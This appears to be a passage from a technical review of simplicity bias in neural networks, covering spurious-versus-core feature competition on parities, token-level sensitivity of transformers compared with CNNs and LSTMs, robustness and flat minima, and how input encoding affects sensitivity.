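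1. On strings where the two features agree, the network gives the correct label a probability of r, so the remaining error signal is 1 − r. These strings make up a share r of the data.
2. On strings where they disagree, the network gives the correct label a probability of only 1 − r, so the error signal is r. These strings make up a share 1 − r.
3. Each group contributes r(1 − r) to the gradient that teaches the core feature, for a total of 2r(1 − r).
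4. With an uninformative spurious feature, r is 1/2 and the total is 1/2. The spurious feature therefore multiplies the gradient by 4r(1 − r).

The factor is 0.64 at r = 0.8, 0.36 at r = 0.9 and 0.04 at r = 0.99. It is zero at r = 1, where both rules fit every example. Once the network has fully learned the spurious rule there, the data provide no training signal for the core rule. In this model, two rules that both fit the data compete during training, and the network ends up with the one that is easier to learn.

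*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a two-layer ReLU network. The true rule is the XOR of two bits, but a linear feature also correlates with the label. When that correlation is as strong as possible, the linear feature inevitably dominates.

For parities, the initial gradients explain which feature has the early advantage. As in the search for hidden bits, larger parities give much weaker signals. When the spurious feature agrees with the label at a rate r below 1, its signal is also multiplied by 2r − 1. A spurious parity the same size as the core parity would therefore have a weaker signal, while a smaller one has a stronger signal unless its agreement with the label is close to chance. A parity's sensitivity and degree both equal its size, so the result cannot show which of them matters.

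The learning order is less clear for staircase functions, which Qiu and colleagues built by taking the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …. Learning each term makes the next easier to learn, so the network learned parts of the core and spurious functions at the same time. When parity training used only 20,000 examples instead of an unlimited supply, many runs ended with little correlation to the core feature. Networks that did learn the core feature often kept separate units that still computed the spurious one, especially at high r.

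The optimizer also affects which feature a network relies on. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained a three-layer feedforward network on staircase functions from the same family. At equal training loss, networks trained with plain gradient descent relied heavily on the simpler spurious feature, while those trained with Adam made more use of the core feature. Researchers usually train transformers with Adam or its variants, so the results for plain gradient descent may overstate how strongly transformers favor the simpler rule.

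### Competing parities in a small transformer

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, ran a similar competition with a small three-layer, GPT-style transformer decoder and compared it with a three-layer feedforward network. Each dataset contains several features on separate blocks of bits. A feature on a block of d bits is the parity of half of those bits, and it agrees with the label in a chosen share of the examples.

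One experiment trained transformers on data with two competing features. The first was always the parity of four bits, and it agreed with the label on 85 percent of examples. The second used three to six bits, and its agreement with the label varied from 50 to 100 percent. With at least 80,000 training examples, and more training steps for larger datasets, transformers learned to use the more reliable feature in every case. They did so even when that feature was a parity of six bits with 90 percent agreement, which is more sensitive than the four-bit parity (6 against 4) and only five points more accurate. Feedforward networks did the same. Any preference for low sensitivity was therefore too weak to outweigh five points of accuracy.

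When Paren held training at 10,000 steps, transformers given more examples learned more slowly, and on large datasets they learned neither feature. The same effect appears with a single noiseless parity of nine bits among 18. A transformer trained on 80,000 examples was still at chance after 10,000 steps but had learned the rule perfectly after 100,000. Stopping training early can therefore make slow learning look like a preference.

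Transformers did worse when one perfectly reliable feature competed with five weak ones, each of which agreed with the label 60 percent of the time. A majority vote of the weak features is right about 68 percent of the time. With 8,000 examples and 100,000 training steps, both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in most settings they did not learn to use the reliable feature when it was a parity of five or more bits. When the weak features were single bits, this failure began only at a parity of seven bits.

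Paren attributes such failures to the transformers' strong bias towards simple functions, but average sensitivity does not explain all of them. When each weak feature is a parity of three bits, the vote has an average sensitivity of 5.6, while a reliable parity of five bits has 5. The networks still did not learn the reliable rule, although it was more accurate and less sensitive. The size of the search fits this result better, since there are 658,008 ways to choose five of the 40 informative bits but only 9,880 ways to choose three.

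The transformer could learn the reliable feature alone, since from 8,000 examples it learned parities of up to eight bits among 16 in a tenth of the steps. But the weak features also made the input several times longer, which enlarges the search even if the network ignores them. Replacing them with random bits would show how much of the failure comes from competition between the features.

The last dataset has five features, which are parities of two to six bits. The 2-bit parity agrees with the label on 60 percent of strings, and each additional bit adds ten points, so the 6-bit parity always agrees. When one parity is wrong, all the smaller ones are wrong too, so a vote among them cannot replace a larger parity. With 8,000 training examples, the best transformer reached about 78 percent accuracy on new strings, close to the 80 percent that the 4-bit parity gives alone. It outperformed every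 feedforward network trained on the same amount of data, and most of those networks overfitted. With more data, the feedforward networks overtook it, and the transformers never fitted their whole training set. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularization and learning rates, so the architecture may not be the only reason for the difference.

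## From bits to tokens, text and images

On Boolean tasks, insensitive rules often depend on few inputs. A transformer that learns juntas well may therefore be biased toward low sensitivity or toward rules with few relevant bits. Vasudeva and colleagues, who proved the weak ordering of parities in very wide transformers, designed an experiment in 2024 to separate these two explanations. They also measured sensitivity in networks trained on images and text, where nobody can list the candidate rules.

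### Replacing one token at a time

A token is one element of a network's input, such as a piece of a word or a square patch of an image. A bit has only one other value, but a token has many possible replacements, so the definition needs a distribution P to draw them from. Token-level sensitivity is

S = the probability that the label changes when a draw from P replaces one randomly chosen token of a random example

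S is normalized sensitivity if the tokens are bits, P always picks the opposite value, and the examples cover all strings evenly. Real examples cover only a tiny part of the input space, so S describes a function only near the data. The team measured S on the training set to compare the functions that different architectures fit to the same examples.

For the synthetic task below, P draws each token in the vocabulary with equal probability. For images and text, P adds Gaussian noise to the vector that represents the original token.

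### When the sparse rule is the more sensitive one

Each synthetic example has 50 tokens and a label of +1 or −1. Each label has its own "sparse" token and a larger set of "frequent" tokens. An example contains the correct label's sparse token one or more times, but not the other label's. It contains frequent tokens from both sets, with a majority from the correct label's set. The remaining tokens are irrelevant.

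Two rules therefore fit every training example. One looks for the sparse token, and the other takes a majority vote of the frequent tokens. (A sparse rule here uses few distinct tokens, whereas a sparse Boolean function uses few positions.)

To see which rule a network had learned, the team altered the test inputs by swapping in the opposite label's sparse token. The sparse rule gets all of these inputs wrong, and the vote gets them all right. The network was a single attention layer with a linear output, trained on 1,000 examples:

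| Sparse tokens per example | Frequent tokens for and against the label | Sensitivity of the sparse rule | Sensitivity of the vote | Accuracy on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 2 | 0 | 0.288 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 and 5 | 0.034 | 0 | stays high |

With three sparse tokens, no single replacement can overturn the sparse rule, while a vote of 3 to 2 is easy to overturn. With one sparse token and a vote of 12 to 5, the sparse rule is easy to overturn, while no single replacement can overturn the vote. The network followed the less sensitive rule in both cases, even in the second, where that rule used many tokens. It did the same in four more settings.

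The value of 0.288 matches a vocabulary of 59 tokens if a tied vote counts as a changed label. Only 1.6 percent of replacements reverse the vote, and the rest comes from ties. This doesn't affect which rule is less sensitive.

The experiment separates sensitivity from sparsity but not from signal strength. In a classifier without attention that adds up one learned weight per token, with all weights starting at zero, the weight on a sparse token after the first gradient step is proportional to the number of sparse tokens per example. The weight on a frequent token is proportional to the lead in the vote divided by the size of the frequent set.

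The sparse tokens then contribute 3² = 9 to the score in the first row, and the frequent ones contribute 1²/16. In the second row, the sparse tokens contribute 1 and the frequent ones 7²/20 = 2.45. This classifier would make the same two choices as the attention layer without any special preference for low sensitivity.

One of the additional settings is more informative because the two contributions are equal (1² and 6²/36): its vote splits 19 to 13, and each frequent set has 36 tokens. The attention layer still followed the vote, which has sensitivity 0. More settings of this kind would make a better test, ideally with an LSTM for comparison, since the published experiment includes no other architecture.

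### Comparisons on images and text

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The team compared them with convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the image, and with fully connected networks (MLPs). For text, they trained a four-layer transformer of the RoBERTa design and a four-layer LSTM from scratch to recognize whether two sentences or questions mean the same. These are the sensitivities after training:

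| Data | Transformer | Other architectures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.0014 and 0.0050 | ResNet-18 0.083, ConvMixer 0.083, DenseNet-121 0.367 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.0098 | CNN 0.045, MLPs 0.051 and 0.056 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.015 | ResNet-18 0.052 |
| ImageNet, pretrained networks | 0.019 | ConvNeXt 0.034 |
| MRPC (sentence pairs) | 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| QQP (question pairs) | 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

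The networks compared on each image dataset had similar training accuracy, so the transformers' low sensitivity isn't due to a worse fit to the data. Like the vision transformer, ConvMixer divides the image into patches, but it uses convolutions instead of attention. Its sensitivity is close to ResNet-18's, so working with patches does not explain the difference. Depth, the number of attention heads and the choice between two optimizers had little effect on the vision transformer's sensitivity. On text, a GPT-2-style transformer, which uses causal attention, was more sensitive than RoBERTa but still much less sensitive than the LSTM.

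The MRPC figure needs careful interpretation because about two thirds of the pairs in that dataset are paraphrases, and a network that gave almost every pair the same label would also have a sensitivity near zero.

The size of the gap also depends on where the noise is added. When Vasudeva and colleagues spread weaker noise over the whole image instead of one patch, ResNet-18 was only about twice as sensitive as the vision transformer, compared with 17 times for patch noise. They recommend patch noise because it separates transformers from other networks more clearly, but a measure chosen because it produces a large gap can't also show that the gap is large. The gap may be larger for patch noise because attention can average away a disturbance in one of a CIFAR-10 image's 64 patches more easily than a disturbance in all of them.

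These comparisons show that transformers end up less sensitive than other networks on the same data. The random-label experiments gave the same kind of evidence for bit strings. None of these comparisons involves two known rules.

### Robustness and flat minima

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. The vision transformers were more accurate than the CNNs on almost all of these corruptions. The link between sensitivity and accuracy here is a correlation across four networks, which also differ in many other ways.

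The team therefore also trained one vision transformer on additional noisy copies of the images, and another with an extra loss term that penalized any change in output when noise hit a random patch. Both had lower sensitivity than the ordinary version of the same network and did better on corrupted images, particularly on noise and blur. The improvement on blur is better evidence of a general benefit than the improvement on noise, because both methods train the network to ignore noise. But the methods may also change other properties of the network, and the results don't show that low sensitivity is why transformers are more robust than CNNs.

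Vasudeva and colleagues also prove a bound for Boolean functions. If each bit keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise takes a random one, the output changes with probability at most

½ · (1 − ρ^(m²)), where m is the maximum sensitivity

The bound is often uninformative because it uses the maximum sensitivity rather than the average. Majority on 40 bits has a maximum sensitivity of 21. At ρ = 0.9, which flips 5 percent of the bits, the bound is nearly 0.5, but the output changes only about 14 percent of the time. Multiplying the flip rate by the average sensitivity of 5 gives a tighter bound of 0.25.

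Robustness to noise at test time also differs from learning from noisy data, where Peters and colleagues argue that the same bias makes transformers less capable.

The penalized vision transformer also reached a flatter minimum. When the researchers added small random noise to the parameters, the average change in the outputs fell from 39.2 to 9.0, and the share of changed predictions fell from 53 to 40 percent. The change in the outputs may exaggerate the effect, because a network can reduce the penalty by producing smaller outputs. The share of changed predictions doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs, and it fell by only a quarter.

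A linear network shows why input noise and parameter noise are related. Its output is the sum of each weight times its input, so any change to the input has the same effect on the output as some change to the weights. For transformers, this intervention shows that lowering sensitivity can flatten the minimum. The argument from sharp minima to rule choice depends on the reverse claim, that a tendency towards flat minima lowers sensitivity.

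### The sentiment datasets that show no difference

In 2022, Bhattamishra and colleagues looked for the same effect on real text and did not find it. They trained transformers and LSTMs with one or two layers to classify the sentiment of film reviews from SST and IMDB. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, as it had on Boolean data, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs.

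The two teams' measures overlap in part. The 2022 team used three measures, two of which replace a word with a random word from the vocabulary. One records how often the label changes, and the other records how far the output probabilities move. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that this kind of word sensitivity is similar in transformers and LSTMs, and they contrast it with their own measure.

But the third measure adds Gaussian noise to a word's vector and counts changed labels, which is almost exactly the later definition, including the noise variance of 15. So the definition can't be the whole explanation, and neither can the choice of data. The 2022 team used held-out examples and the later team mainly used training examples, but the later team found the same gap when they repeated the measurement on held-out examples.

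The two studies still differ in other ways. One used sentiment tasks and the other paraphrase tasks, and the later networks were deeper. The later team also rescaled each word vector to a standard size before adding noise. Without rescaling, the same noise disturbs a network less if its word vectors grow during training, and this growth may differ between transformers and LSTMs. Training both architectures on both kinds of task, with and without rescaling, would show which difference matters.

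The noise is also large. If the entries of a word vector have variance 1, noise of variance 15 leaves a correlation of only 0.25 between the original and noisy vectors. The noise was meant to keep the new token close to the old one, but at this strength the test is more like replacing a word with a random vector that belongs to no word. At a variance of 4, the correlation is still only 0.45, and the LSTM was again more sensitive.

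On SST, the two word-replacement measures were higher in networks with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. The noise measure, the kind that separates the architectures on paraphrase data, had no clear relation to that gap, so it was less informative about generalization here. A pretrained RoBERTa model was less sensitive and more accurate than either network trained from scratch. Since RoBERTa is a transformer, its pretraining or its size must account for the difference from the other transformers.

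### A worst-case definition reverses the comparison

By one measure, random attention layers are more sensitive than fully connected ones. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, calculate the most that changing one word vector can move a layer's output, relative to the size of the output. As the number of words n grows, this maximum shrinks like 1/√n for a fully connected layer with random weights, but it does not shrink for a random softmax attention layer, as long as the word vectors have somewhat more entries than the text has words.

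The proof shows that some change to a word makes a constant fraction of the other positions put nearly all their attention on it. Their outputs then depend mostly on that word. A random change is unlikely to do this, so the average effect of random changes can be small even when the worst case is large, as with the AND function on bits.

Bombari and Mondelli treat high sensitivity as an advantage, because one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. They prove that a classifier on top of random fully connected features can't learn to distinguish two texts that differ in a single word, whereas one on top of random attention features can. Their result concerns the full output of one untrained layer, not labels. It doesn't contradict the low average sensitivity of trained transformers, but it means that transformers are less sensitive only under some definitions of sensitivity.

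### Withheld regions with three values per position

The 2024 study *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* repeats the withheld-region experiments on inputs that can take more than two values. In one task, each of 15 positions holds −1, 0 or 1, the target is x₁x₂, and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1 in every training example. The min-degree rule is x₁ + x₂ − 1, as on bits. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the transformer instead settled very close to

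½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)

This polynomial has degree 4 and looks complicated, but on all nine pairs of values it equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. The training data fit this rule because the smaller of 1 and x₂ is always x₂. On the four unseen pairs, the rules compare as follows:

| x₁ and x₂ | Target x₁x₂ | Min-degree rule | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
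| −1 and 0, in either order | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Token-level sensitivity accounts for this result better than degree does. There are 12 ways to connect an unseen pair to another pair by replacing one value. The output differs across 4 of these connections for the learned rule, 6 for the target and all 12 for the min-degree rule. No consistent rule has fewer than 4, though some others also have 4, including one that outputs 0 on every unseen pair. If the size of each change also counts, the least sensitive rule gives values between −0.25 and −0.75 on the unseen pairs, and the transformer did not learn that rule.

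On bits, the least sensitive rule is also to take the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which gives −1 on the withheld strings. Large transformers learned the min-degree rule on that task, while Ma and colleagues' smaller ones came closer to the least sensitive rule. The learning rate may partly explain this difference, since the large transformers used 0.00001 and the smaller ones used rates at least ten times higher. In the 2024 study, the network trained at 0.00001 on the three-valued task had not settled after 6 million steps, but it still seemed to be heading for a rule dominated by x₁x₂ rather than the min-degree rule.

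The transformer did learn the min-degree rule in a second task, where the values ran from −2 to 2, the target was the constant 1, and x₁ was always 1 in training. It learned the constant and ignored x₁. A constant also has the lowest possible sensitivity, so degree and sensitivity favor the same rule in this task.

For random-features models, whether the min-degree theorem holds depends on how the input values are encoded. The study proves that it still holds in the limit of many inputs if the values are equally spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane, of which +1 and −1 are the two-point case. It can fail with ordinary integers. For example, on the constant target with x₁ fixed at 1, a model with the activation (1 + x)² converges to 0.6 + 0.4x₁, although the lower-degree constant 1 also fits. The square x₁² is always 1 for bits, but with three or more integer values it is a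 separate function that correlates with others, so the model no longer penalizes each polynomial independently.

A transformer usually assigns each symbol its own learned vector, so it never receives the numbers −1, 0 and 1. Renaming the three symbols as points on a circle would then change nothing in its training. But x₁ + x₂ − 1 is no longer linear in the new names, so the min-degree rule can change. Token-level sensitivity with uniformly drawn replacements does not change under such renaming, because it depends only on whether two symbols are the same.

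### Swapping two codes reverses the ranking

Sensitivity still depends on how an encoding divides information among the tokens. Suppose there are four objects, A to D. Training includes only A, with the label +1, and B, with the label −1. Here are two ways to write the objects in two bits:

| Object | Training label | First encoding | Second encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1, +1 | +1, +1 |
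| B | −1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| C | none | −1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| D | none | −1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The second encoding only swaps the codes of C and D. Now compare two rules that fit the training data, one that gives +1 to A and C and one that gives +1 to A and D:

| Objects labelled +1 | Average sensitivity, first encoding | Average sensitivity, second encoding |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1 (the second bit) | 2 (the product of the bits) |
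| A and D | 2 (the product of the bits) | 1 (the second bit) |

The training strings and labels are identical under both encodings, so training produces the same network. If that network copies the second bit, it labels C as +1 under the first encoding and −1 under the second. Sensitivity correctly predicts its behaviour in both cases when computed on the bits the network receives. But sensitivity can't determine which of the two rules about the objects is simpler, because the answer depends on the encoding.

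Under a third encoding, each object is a single token. Replacing an object with another chosen at random changes the label with probability 2/3 under either rule, so sensitivity predicts no preference. The network would also have no basis for preferring either rule, since it has never seen the tokens for C and D.
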